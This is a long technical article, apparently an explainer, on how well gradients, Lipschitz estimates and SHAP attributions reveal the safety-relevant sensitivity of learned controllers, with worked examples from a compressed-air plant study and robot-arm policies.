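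Kucherenko and Iooss review a theorem that supports the method. It applies to differentiable functions whose inputs vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An input's share of the output's variance, including its interactions with other inputs, is at most its mean squared gradient divided by the product of 9.87 and the output's variance. A small mean squared gradient therefore proves that the input has little influence over the range. The exact switch isn't differentiable, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The steep switch has a mean squared gradient of 12,000, which would alert anyone whose sample included the band. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that, for highly nonlinear models, ranking inputs by gradient can give very different results from ranking them by variance.

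### Saturation and thresholds

A compressor already at full power can't respond to a slightly larger shortage, so its command is saturated and the gradient is zero. That zero is correct locally but distorts an average over states. A policy with a gain of 5 in a tenth of the sampled states and a saturated command in the rest has a mean gain of 0.5, the same as a policy with a gain of 0.5 everywhere. Near the small tank's target pressure, however, k is 2.5 for the first policy and 0.25 for the second.

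Learned policies often saturate. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) found that policies free to choose any action between two limits tended to choose the limits themselves, especially in simulated walking and running. Policies restricted to the two limits generally performed about as well. Penalizing large actions during training can reduce this tendency. Without such a penalty, much of a policy's behaviour may consist of switching between the limits, where the gradient of the executed action is least informative.

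The result also depends on where the engineer takes the derivative. If software outside the network clips commands at full power, the network's raw output may have a large gradient while the machine can't respond. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) measured the gradients of robot policies and left out states in which the action reached 80% of its limit, because clipping flattens the measured sensitivity. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, deals with saturation by averaging gradients along a path from a reference input.

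Thresholds cause a related error. When Bezold and colleagues swept the demand forecast, their multi-compressor policies responded in jumps as more machines switched on, and a mean over random states doesn't show where those jumps are. One of the three compressors runs at a fixed speed and switches on at a command of around 50%, so a rise from 49% to 51% can start a 30-kilowatt machine even if the network's gradient is tiny.

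Training itself can create steep transitions, for a reason that *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) works out. Many training methods learn a critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s, and adjust the policy towards the action with the highest estimate. At that action, the slope of Q with respect to a is zero. It must remain zero as the state changes, which gives

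J = −(∂²Q/∂a²)⁻¹ · ∂²Q/∂a∂s

If Q is almost flat around the best action, the first factor is very large, and a tiny change in the state can change the action a lot. But a flat Q also means neighbouring actions have nearly equal estimated rewards. So a large gradient may appear where the choice of action hardly matters, or where the critic has failed to learn that it does.

### Units, signs and combinations

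A gradient's size depends on the input's units. Measuring pressure in millibars instead of bars divides the gradient by 1,000 and could move pressure from first to last in a ranking. Bezold and colleagues normalized their inputs, which helps, but normalized inputs can still have different ranges. In one of their data sets, pressure ran from about −0.3 to 0.3, whereas forecasts approached 1. If two inputs have linear effects and can change the output by the same amount, one that spans 0.6 will have a gradient 1.7 times as large as one that spans 1. This difference alone probably doesn't explain why pressure came first in their results, since the policy in the one-compressor setup was sensitive to almost nothing else. When the gradients are closer, engineers should multiply each one by its input's usual range.

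Without the absolute value, a policy whose output rises steeply over half the range and falls equally steeply over the other half would have an average gradient of zero. But taking the absolute value also discards the direction of the response. A reversed air-tank policy, which makes 5 more units of air for each bar *above* target, gets the same score as the original, even though excess pressure in the large tank then grows by half at every step instead of shrinking. An engineer can guard against this by also reporting how often the gradient has the wrong sign.

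Scoring inputs separately also hides their combined effect. The Ant robot has 111 readings, and small gradients across that many inputs can add up to a large response even though none stands out in a ranking. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such combinations in Atari game policies by collecting gradients from the states visited during play and finding the single direction across all pixels that best matches them. Policies trained to resist small errors still had sensitive directions, in more scattered and spikier patterns than those of ordinary policies.

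### Masked gradients

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* cites earlier studies in which small input gradients tended to accompany robustness in image classifiers. Small gradients are therefore some evidence that a policy is insensitive to its inputs. But gradient masking, which weakens some attacks, can also make a model look insensitive, because the gradient then carries no useful information about the model's response.

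*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference. Seven relied on masking gradients, by using operations without a proper derivative, adding randomness, or making the computation so deep that gradients vanished or exploded. Attacks designed to get around these obstacles defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

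Masking can also mislead someone who only wants to measure robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the CLEVER score, which samples gradients around an input and uses the largest to estimate how steep the network can get. Goodfellow's reply, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), put a staircase function in front of a network to round each input to one of a few hundred levels. The network works almost as before, but its gradient is zero nearly everywhere, so CLEVER scores it as if it were constant. Because CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, Goodfellow then replaced each jump with a narrow ramp, much like the steep switch. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient as small as one likes. Rounding inside a computer can have the same effect without any warning to the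 user.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) answers that many random samples will probably fall outside a small masked region, and that a smooth function can replace a known staircase function when the software computes the gradient. The replacement works for a controller whose pressure sensor rounds to the nearest 0.1 bar, because the engineer knows about the rounding. It doesn't help with a steep region that training created and nobody has found.

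One warning sign of masking is that a random search finds harmful inputs where a gradient-guided search finds none. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs and cautioned that they might not cover every case, but others began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reject this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* because some masked models don't show the signs.

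A simple precaution for a controller is to compare the gradient with the effect of a realistic change. Moving x by 0.1 from a random starting point detects the steep switch about one time in ten, compared with one in 10,000 for the gradient, and it detects the exact switch just as easily. However, it will usually miss a spike in the output that is much narrower than 0.1, because both ends of the step will usually fall outside the spike.

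### Why the largest sampled gradient is only a lower bound

A safety argument can use an upper bound on sensitivity, a number L such that moving the readings by a distance d never changes the action by more than L·d. The smallest such number is the policy's Lipschitz constant. If it is 5 units of air per bar, a sensor error of 0.1 bar changes the output by at most half a unit. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states that, for a differentiable function, this constant is the supremum of the gradient's size over all inputs, meaning the smallest value that the gradient's size never exceeds.

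A sample contains only some of those inputs, and the gradient may be larger at the others. The largest sampled gradient is therefore only a lower bound on the policy's sensitivity, and safety requires an upper bound. For the steep switch, L is 15,000, but the largest sampled gradient would be 0 in 92% of 800-point samples. The exact switch has no Lipschitz constant.

Jordan and Dimakis measured the shortfall on classifiers small enough for them to compute L exactly. The largest gradient in a random sample was 42% too low on images of digits and 33% too low on synthetic data. CLEVER was 37% too low on the digits and 28% too high on the synthetic data. Goodfellow wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." An error of 42% could make an air tank's control loop appear stable when it isn't. If the largest sampled gradient gives a k of 1.5, the loop appears stable at every pressure, but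 the true maximum k would be about 2.6.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, are more optimistic about sampling. In a classifier with two inputs, the largest gradient at the training points was 135.8, and sampling a million points across the whole input range raised it only to 144.2. They suggest that classifiers are steepest at the boundaries between classes, where there are usually training examples nearby. Sampling is less reassuring for a controller, because its training may include few examples at the pressures where an emergency response begins. A million points also cover the delivery vehicle's 48 input dimensions much less densely than they cover two.

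Simple guaranteed upper bounds on L are very loose. One is the product of the greatest possible slopes of the network's layers. For a standard image classifier, Khromov and Singh found that this product was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest sampled gradient. Jordan and Dimakis prove, under a common assumption about computational difficulty, that no fast algorithm can approximate L well for every ReLU network. It is still possible to certify bounds on gradients over a limited region. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022), for example, gives a method for doing so.

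### When the other inputs don't stay fixed

Even an exact gradient gives the change in action when one input changes and the rest stay the same. In a running plant, the action soon changes the other inputs too. Malili studied the consequences using policies for simulated robot arms, trained on 200 human demonstrations per task to move a can or fit a nut. The policies received a noisy reading of the object's position and an exact reading of the gripper's position.

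Policies trained with more noise responded less to the object reading. To measure this, Malili shifted the reading by 5 millimetres each way, computed the gradient of the arm's movement, and divided it by the gradient for a policy trained without noise. For one type of network, trained on the can task with 12 millimetres of noise, the ratio was 0.25. If this ratio measures robustness, it suggests that a 10-millimetre error in the reading should shift the arm's aim a quarter as far as it would under the policy trained without noise.

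Malili then ran the arms with a reading of the object's position that stayed 10 millimetres off throughout. In all 15 policies that passed the study's validity checks, the aim shifted by more than the gradient ratio implied, and in eight of them it shifted by at least 80% of the error. This happened because the policies also used the gripper's position to locate the object. Human demonstrators steer towards the object, so in their demonstrations the gripper's position is a rough guide to where the object is. In operation, though, the policy moves the gripper towards the false position, and the gripper's new position then appears to confirm the error.

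Low gradients also coincided with poor performance. The table shows the results for that type of network on the can task with perfect readings.

| Noise in training | Gradient relative to noise-free policy | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.53 | 88% |
| 12 mm | 0.25 | 65% |
| 24 mm | 0.09 | 22% |

An open-loop check would have rated the last policy the most robust to errors in the object's position. The relationship was regular enough for Malili to predict the success rates of policies trained at two new noise levels before running them. The predictions were 76.0% and 40.2%, and the results were 75.8% and 37.5%. A curve based on the training noise alone predicted them about as well, so the gradient may not be the cause. The relationship was also weak in a simpler type of network. The predictions relied on closed-loop runs of the earlier policies, and without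 those runs an engineer could easily have taken the low gradients for a good sign.

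## What do Shapley values and similar attributions show?

A gradient gives a controller's response to a tiny change from one state. Engineers use feature attribution to explain how much each input contributes to the difference between the action in that state and the controller's usual action. The result depends on what counts as usual, and it is easy to mistake for information about the controller's gain or the plant's safety.

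### Dividing an action among its inputs

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members, in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. No party has a majority, but any two together do, so all three have a Shapley value of one third, even though C has far fewer seats.

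For a policy, the inputs are the players and the action in a given state is the payoff. Let v(S) be the action when only the inputs in the set S are known. Now reveal the inputs one at a time, and record how much the action changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i, and n is the number of inputs. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

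Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency, also called completeness: the values add up to the action minus the action with no inputs known.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- Nullity: an input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if a policy is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

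Take a small policy for one compressor. Its inputs are the pressure shortfall p and the expected demand d, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and its command is a percentage of full power:

u = 20 + 30p + 10d + 40pd

The last term makes a shortfall raise the command more when demand is high. Suppose both inputs are now 1, and an unknown input is set to 0, its value in a quiet factory at target pressure.

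| Inputs known | Command |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Shortfall only | 50% |
| Demand only | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

If the shortfall comes first, it adds 30 percentage points, and demand then adds 50. If demand comes first, it adds 10, and the shortfall then adds 70. The Shapley values are therefore 50 for the shortfall and 30 for demand, and they add up to the 80 points between 20% and 100%.

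Shapley values split the 40 points from the interaction evenly between the inputs, so they don't show that the inputs interact. The policy u = 20 + 50p + 30d would get the same values in this state. But if the demand forecast dropped to 0 during the shortage, the first policy would cut its command by 50 points and the second would cut it by 30.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which dates from 2017, divides the action by following a path instead of revealing inputs one by one. The path runs in a straight line from a reference state r to the actual state s. For each input, the method averages the gradient along the path and multiplies it by the distance that the input moved:

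IGⱼ = (sⱼ − rⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂π/∂sⱼ evaluated at r + α(s − r), dα

For the compressor, the gradient with respect to the shortfall is 30 + 40d, which averages 50 as d rises from 0 to 1 along the path. The gradient with respect to demand is 10 + 40p, which averages 30. These match the Shapley values, but the two methods can differ. If the output were p²d, the Shapley values would be ½ each, while integrated gradients would give ⅔ to p and ⅓ to d.

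Averaging gradients along a path helps with saturation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of an output 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. At x = 1 the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of 0.034, but integrated gradients attributes the full 0.993 to x.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. For the steep switch from the previous section, a sum with 20 steps between x = 0 and x = 1 would miss the narrow band and return 0 instead of 1. The engineer can detect this error because the attributions should add up to the change in output, and here they don't. For the exact switch, no number of steps is enough. The Shapley value is correctly 1 in both cases because it is calculated from outputs, not gradients.

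### What "missing" means

A network needs a number for every input, so anyone computing v(S) must decide what to feed it in place of the unknown ones. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes three common choices. The first is a fixed value, such as the zeros in the compressor example. The second is independent (or marginal) sampling, which draws the missing values from recorded data regardless of the known inputs and averages the resulting outputs. The third is conditional sampling, which draws only values that occur together with the known inputs. The recorded data are called the background set. The standard SHAP software for black-box models uses independent sampling by default.

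An example shows how much the choice matters. A tank has two redundant pressure sensors that always agree in normal operation. Their scaled readings, x₁ and x₂, average zero over the background set, and both are now 1. The table gives the Shapley values of the two readings for three policies.

| Policy | Independent sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
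| x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) | 11 and −10 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The first policy ignores the second sensor. Under independent sampling, knowing x₂ therefore leaves the expected output at 0, so x₁ gets all the credit. Under conditional sampling, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so either reading alone determines the output and the two readings share the credit.

Researchers disagree about whether independent or conditional sampling is better. Independent sampling always gives an attribution of zero to an input that the policy doesn't use. Beechey and colleagues mostly prefer conditional sampling, because independent sampling can give the policy combinations of input values that correspond to no valid state, and they regard the policy's responses to those combinations as uninterpretable.

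All three policies issue the same command as long as the sensors agree. Lin and colleagues prove that when two models give the same output for every realistic input, conditional sampling gives them the same attributions. They consider this property reasonable, and it is for explaining normal operation, but sensor faults produce inputs that don't occur in normal data. If the first sensor reads 0.1 too high, the command rises by 0.1 under the first policy, 0.05 under the second and 1.1 under the third. Independent attributions can distinguish these policies and conditional ones can't, though an engineer worried about a sensor fault can measure its effect more directly by shifting that sensor's reading alone.

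Redundancy also makes a ranking computed for one policy poor evidence about a retrained version of it. If two sensors carry the same information, the reward doesn't favor using either one, so one training run may produce a policy that relies on the first and another run a policy that relies on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, in such cases, no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two equally good models rely on the sensors in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it isn't stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked. Averaging attributions over many trained models does this by giving the sensors equal credit.

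### Zero attribution, full gain

A policy can be sensitive to an input whose attribution is zero. Suppose a policy has one input, x, and outputs x, and the background set has mean zero. The attribution of x is the policy's output minus its average output over the background set, which equals x. At x = 0 the attribution is therefore zero, but the gain is still 1.

For the air tank, pressure therefore gets zero attribution at the target pressure, whatever the policy's gain. But the gain near the target determines whether errors shrink, as in the large tank, or grow, as in the small one.

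For any linear policy, an input's Shapley value under independent sampling is its gain multiplied by its distance from the background average. A low average attribution can therefore mean that the policy hardly responds to the input, or that the input hardly moves. Good control keeps the regulated input nearly constant, so the better a policy regulates pressure, the less important pressure looks in data recorded under that policy's control. For example, if a policy with a gain of 5 units of air per bar keeps pressure within 0.02 bar of its target, pressure never accounts for more than 0.1 units of the command.

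Changing the background alone can also change an attribution. In the compressor example, if the reference is a busy factory with no shortfall but d = 1, the command with no inputs known is 30%. The shortfall then accounts for all 70 points of the increase, and demand is credited with 0 instead of 30. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case and conclude that both attributions are correct, because each is based on a different comparison. They also describe an earlier finding that replacing a baseline of zeros with average values can reverse the sign of most features' integrated gradients.

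No choice of baseline is neutral. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. A SHAP plot is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states the background set. For example, "demand contributed 30 points" is unclear without a comparison such as "compared with a quiet night".

### Why attributions can be no better than guessing

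Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for models as flexible as neural networks, no reading of these attributions, however careful, is guaranteed to recover even the direction of the policy's response.

Suppose an engineer uses only an attribution to decide whether a policy's output rises or falls as an input increases near a given state. The engineer's rule has two success rates, one for policies whose output rises and one for policies whose output falls, each measured on the policy where the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 50% and 50%. Always answering "rises" gives 100% and 0%. Any rule that ignores the policy has rates that add up to 100%, and the theorem states that a rule based on the attribution can't guarantee a higher total. In the language of statistical tests,

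specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The same limit applies to other questions about local behaviour, such as whether the output responds to the input at all.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here applies to policies that are a sum of separate functions, one for each input. For such a policy, a linear method gives each input the attribution that its own function would get alone.

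There are two main assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the state, and the background includes some values outside the neighbourhood the engineer is asking about. Second, the class of models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Two policies, each with a single input, illustrate the proof. The background data are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the current state is x = 0.1.

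- Policy A outputs x everywhere. Its average output is 0, so its attribution is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.
- Policy B outputs −x, except that it levels off at 0.106 when x is below −0.106. Its average output is −0.2, so its attribution is −0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.1.

The attributions are equal, but near x = 0.1 the policies respond in opposite directions. The attribution depends on the current output and on an average over the background, and a function's values far from the current state can be chosen to give the required average. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result that, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, the class contains a model with both. So a positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the input raises the output, nor does a zero attribution imply that the input has no effect.

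This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might rarely resemble policy B. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this in two ways. They first calculated how often the attribution has the wrong sign in a simple family of functions, a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a suitable background, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

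They then tested neural networks on five standard data tables and three sets of images, training ten networks for each. They moved each tested feature by up to 10% of its range in both directions and recorded whether the output rose and how much it varied. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the data tables, but all the methods were close to guessing on the images.

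None of these networks was a controller. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that gradients did better on the tabular data because networks trained on such data can be quite simple. A policy with a handful of inputs may be simple too. The experiments give reason to doubt SHAP as a guide to a controller's local response, but they don't give an error rate for controllers.

The theorem leaves several methods intact. If the policy is linear and the engineer knows it, attributions reveal its behaviour exactly. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient answers correctly. For larger changes, the engineer can query the policy directly. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the chance that n random queries detect a response of size ε within a distance δ, if the policy's Lipschitz constant is at most L:

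1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With inputs and outputs scaled to 1 and L = 1, five queries have a 92% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%. If L is 15,000, as it is for the steep switch, the formula gives about 86,000 queries for a 90% chance. For ten inputs changed together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries even when L is 1. Direct queries therefore take little compute for one input at a time, provided the engineer has a bound on the policy's steepness.

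### Impossible inputs and deliberate deception

Independent sampling can create inputs that never occur. For the delivery vehicle, it might combine 24 range readings from one position with 24 from another, which together describe a room that doesn't exist. Training didn't cover such inputs, so the network's outputs for them may not be sensible, but they still count toward the Shapley values like any others.

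*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of an input. Slack and colleagues started with classifiers that decided purely by race or gender, using data on criminal defendants, neighbourhood crime and loan applicants. They then trained a detector to distinguish real records from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. The finished system applied the discriminatory rule to records that looked real and a harmless rule to the rest. For SHAP, they used a background of ten cluster centres, each summarizing a group of similar records. They reported that neither method flagged race or gender as important for any test record.

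The deception works because the model behaves differently on unrealistic inputs. The developer of a factory controller is unlikely to create such a difference on purpose, but ordinary training can produce one by accident. Lin and colleagues bound the effect. Suppose two models agree on all realistic inputs, their outputs lie between −1 and 1, and 30% of the filled-in inputs are realistic. Their average outputs for a given set of known inputs can then differ by up to 1.4, out of a possible 2.

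Conditional sampling removes this problem, because all the filled-in inputs are realistic. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which it exposed features that a model had been built to hide. However, it requires estimating which values occur together, which they warn is complex and prone to error. It also hides differences in how policies respond to faults, as the redundant sensors showed. Reporting both kinds of attribution is safer than choosing one, and a large gap between them is a good reason to test the policy on inputs where the sensors disagree.

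### Summed outputs and sampled orders

A policy with several actions has a separate set of Shapley values for each action. Users of attribution software sometimes add the actions first to get a single plot. Because Shapley values are linear, this also adds the attributions, so shifts of load between compressors cancel, as they do in summed gradients.

Attributions can also cancel when averaged over states. Beechey and colleagues prove that, with conditional sampling and a background that matches how often the policy visits each state, every input's average attribution to an action's probability is exactly zero. This happens because the values measure departures from the policy's average behaviour. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation but, as with gradients, loses the direction of the effect.

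Computing the values adds another source of error. An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of inputs. Nine inputs have 512 sets, so with 100 background records the calculation takes 51,200 evaluations of the policy, which a small network can finish in seconds. The delivery vehicle's 48 range readings have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs, beyond which software has to estimate the values from a sample of sets.

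The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the compressor example, the shortfall adds either 30 or 70 points, depending on the order. Its estimated Shapley value of 50 has a standard error of 2 points with 100 random orders and 0.2 points with 10,000. Sampling error matters most when two inputs are close together in a ranking.

Sampling error doesn't affect the sum of the attributions, unlike the error in integrated gradients. For each order in which the inputs are changed, the changes in output add up to the full difference, so their averages do too, even if the division among inputs is inaccurate. KernelSHAP, the usual software method for black-box models, samples sets of inputs and fits a weighted regression constrained to give the correct total. Repeating the calculation with new samples gives a better indication of the error than checking the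 sum.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Even exact Shapley values for a policy explain only its action, not how the controlled system responds. In the air tank example, the policy adds 2 units of air when pressure is 0.4 bar below target. Against a background centred on the target, SHAP attributes both units to the pressure reading, whichever tank the policy runs on.

We can attribute the next pressure instead of the action. Without the reading, the policy would make no correction, and the pressure in either tank would stay 0.4 bar from its target. With the reading, the pressure ends up 0.2 bar from its target in the large tank and 0.6 bar in the small tank. So the same reading brings the pressure 0.2 bar closer to the target in the large tank and pushes it 0.2 bar further away in the small one.

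Beechey and colleagues separate three things that an engineer might want to explain. Behaviour is the action the policy takes. An outcome is a consequence of its actions, such as the return it collects. A prediction is an estimate of that return, for example from a critic. Their example is a vehicle that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles. The vehicle turns right, although the road to the left is just as short. At the second junction, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. The vehicle loses 1 point for each action and gains 10 for reaching the destination.

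| What is explained | First junction: direction and distance | Second junction: direction and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0 and 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

These values are calculated by conditional sampling over the two junctions. If neither item is known, the vehicle would turn right half the time. Either item identifies the junction and raises the probability of the correct turn from 0.5 to 1, so the two items share the 0.5 increase.

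At the first junction, the vehicle collects 8 points whichever way it turns, so the sign has no effect on the outcome. At the second, a correct turn leads to 9 points and a wrong one to −1, so guessing would average 4. Reading the sign is therefore worth 5 points more than guessing, or 2.5 for each of the two items. An engineer who looked only at behaviour would rate the two signs as equally important, even though misreading the first is harmless and misreading the second ends the journey.

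The attributions differ for predictions of the return. The average return over the two junctions is 8.5. Knowing that the vehicle is at the first junction lowers the estimate to 8, so both items get negative attributions, even though the sign there does not affect the return.

SHAP applied to a policy explains the policy's behaviour, because v(S), the value assigned to a set S of inputs, depends only on the policy's output. Applied to a critic, SHAP explains the critic's predictions of return. It explains outcomes only if v(S) is the return that the closed loop produces when the policy acts without the inputs outside S in the state being explained and with all its inputs in every other state. Computing that return requires a model of the plant or runs on the plant itself.

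Explaining the critic's predicted return is a poor substitute for explaining the outcome. Beechey and colleagues show this with noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is zero in every position and every square gets zero attribution. But when the agent must block or lose, the outcome attributions are highest for the opponent's two marks, which show where to block.

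Expected return is the wrong outcome to attribute in a safety case, because it can be high for a policy that occasionally crashes. Beechey and colleagues note that their framework can extend to other outcomes, and the probability of entering a harmful state would be a natural choice. Attributing that probability would show which readings the policy depends on to stay safe in a given state, but the probability itself would still have to come from running or analysing the closed loop.

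Computation time is another obstacle, since an exact explanation takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this time by training one network to estimate v(S) and a second to output the Shapley values directly. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, the resulting Shapley values for outcomes had a mean squared error below 0.01. When explaining behaviour, they also replaced the first network with a single randomly sampled state at each training step, which halved the total training time and made the values more accurate.

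Beechey and Şimşek then explained behaviour in larger versions with 24, 30 and 36 inputs, the last with at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states. The number of training updates stayed roughly constant, at about 0.7 to 0.8 million for the second network, but exact values could not be computed at this size, so the accuracy of the explanations is unknown. They say continuous states remain difficult, because recorded experience covers them too thinly to show which values occur together. This affects most industrial controllers, since pressures, speeds and temperatures are all continuous.

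## What did engineers find when they used the methods together?

Each of these methods can mislead, so some engineers run several on the same policy and compare the results. Bezold and colleagues did this for a factory's compressed-air system, using sweeps, gradients and SHAP. In *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI* (2022), Raz, Nolan and colleagues examined a policy for the emergency descent of a high-speed aircraft. They changed the flight conditions, applied SHAP and compared the flight with the fastest one possible. Both teams found that their methods mostly identified the same inputs, although some of that agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

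### The compressed-air plant

The factory makes tools. Its compressed-air system has one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors, each rated at 30 kilowatts, and about 5 cubic metres of storage in tanks and pipes. Bezold and colleagues recorded pressure, air flow and power use every 5 seconds for about two weeks, then used the measurements to set up a simulator. In the simulator, the pressure p follows

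p(t + Δt) = p(t) + ΔV · p(t) / V

where ΔV is the air produced minus the air consumed during a step, and V is the storage volume. At 8 bar, a surplus of 0.01 cubic metres per second adds 1% of the storage volume in one 5-second step, which raises the pressure by 0.08 bar.

The policy receives the pressure, a forecast of air demand and the current level of each compressor. It returns a setpoint for each compressor, which lower-level controllers carry out. The reward is minus the sum of three terms: electricity, a penalty for pressure above a reference value, and a penalty for switching the fixed-speed compressor more often than its manufacturer allows.

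The team trained policies for four setups, 1C1F, 3C1F, 3C3F and 3C5F, labelled by the number of compressors (C) and forecast steps (F). Moderate changes to the penalty weights altered the balance between energy use, pressure control and switching, but not the general strategy.

They then tested a trained policy against the factory's recorded demand on a representative day. It kept the average pressure lower than the installed controller had, stayed within the 8-bar limit and used about 4% less energy. This is the study's most direct evidence about safety because it covers a whole trajectory, but it covers only one day, and Bezold and colleagues left a broader evaluation to future work. The result also appears to depend on the simulator, because recorded data can't show how the pressure in the real tank would have responded to commands that were never given.

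### Sweeps, gradients and attributions

In each sweep, the team fixed the pressure at 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 or 8.3 bar and raised the demand forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. In 1C1F, the output rose smoothly with the forecast. With three compressors, it rose in jumps as more machines came on, much as it would under an ordinary compressor schedule. Bezold and colleagues concluded that the policy had learned a physically plausible strategy.

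Three of those five pressures are above the 8-bar limit, and none is below 7.9. So the sweeps are a reasonable check on how the policy responds near the limit and just past it, but they provide little evidence about how it responds to a serious shortage of air.

The gradient analysis used 800 random states. For SHAP, the team used a background set of 1,024 random states and explained the policy's output at 120 others. For each method, they averaged the absolute values for each input and divided by the largest average, so the top input always scores 1.00. This makes the two rankings easy to compare but removes the size of the gain.

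Pressure ranked first in all four setups with both methods. In 1C1F, little else mattered, and the forecast scored 0.13 with SHAP and 0.10 with the gradient. In 3C1F, the forecast scored 0.99 with SHAP, almost level with pressure, but 0.54 with the gradient.

The team also plotted SHAP values against the inputs in 3C1F. Low pressure pushed the output up and high pressure pushed it down, in a nearly straight line. A higher forecast pushed the output up. The plots show the sign of each SHAP value, which the averages discard, so they would reveal a policy that made more air as pressure rose. Of the three checks, this one gives good evidence that the policy responds in the right direction over the sampled states.

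Finally, the team broke nine single decisions down into the contribution of each input, pairing minimum, nominal and maximum pressure with forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100%. At nominal pressure, the forecast contributed −5.57 when it was 0% and +3.65 when it was 100%. At 50%, its contribution was at most 0.1 in size at all three pressures. A 50% forecast is close to the background average, so a contribution this small doesn't mean the policy had stopped using the forecast.

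The summed outputs run from −9.77, at maximum pressure with no expected demand, to 6.85, at minimum pressure with full demand. But if each setpoint is a fraction of the compressor's maximum, the three should add up to between 0 and 3. The SHAP values therefore seem to describe the network's raw output, before it is limited to what the compressors can do. If so, some of the attribution in these plots may be for changes that never reached a compressor, such as a move from −9 to −5 when every compressor is already off.

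### A disagreement about one compressor

SHAP and the gradient conflicted most clearly in 3C3F.

| Input | SHAP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressor level 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| First forecast | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Third forecast | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Compressor level 3 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Second forecast | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Compressor level 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Compressor level 1 ranks second by SHAP, just above the first forecast, but sixth by gradient. The 0.01 gap between second and third place in the SHAP column means little with 120 test states. The difference between the input's SHAP value of 0.28 and its gradient value of 0.08 is harder to dismiss, because the input matters about as much as expected demand by SHAP but hardly matters by gradient.

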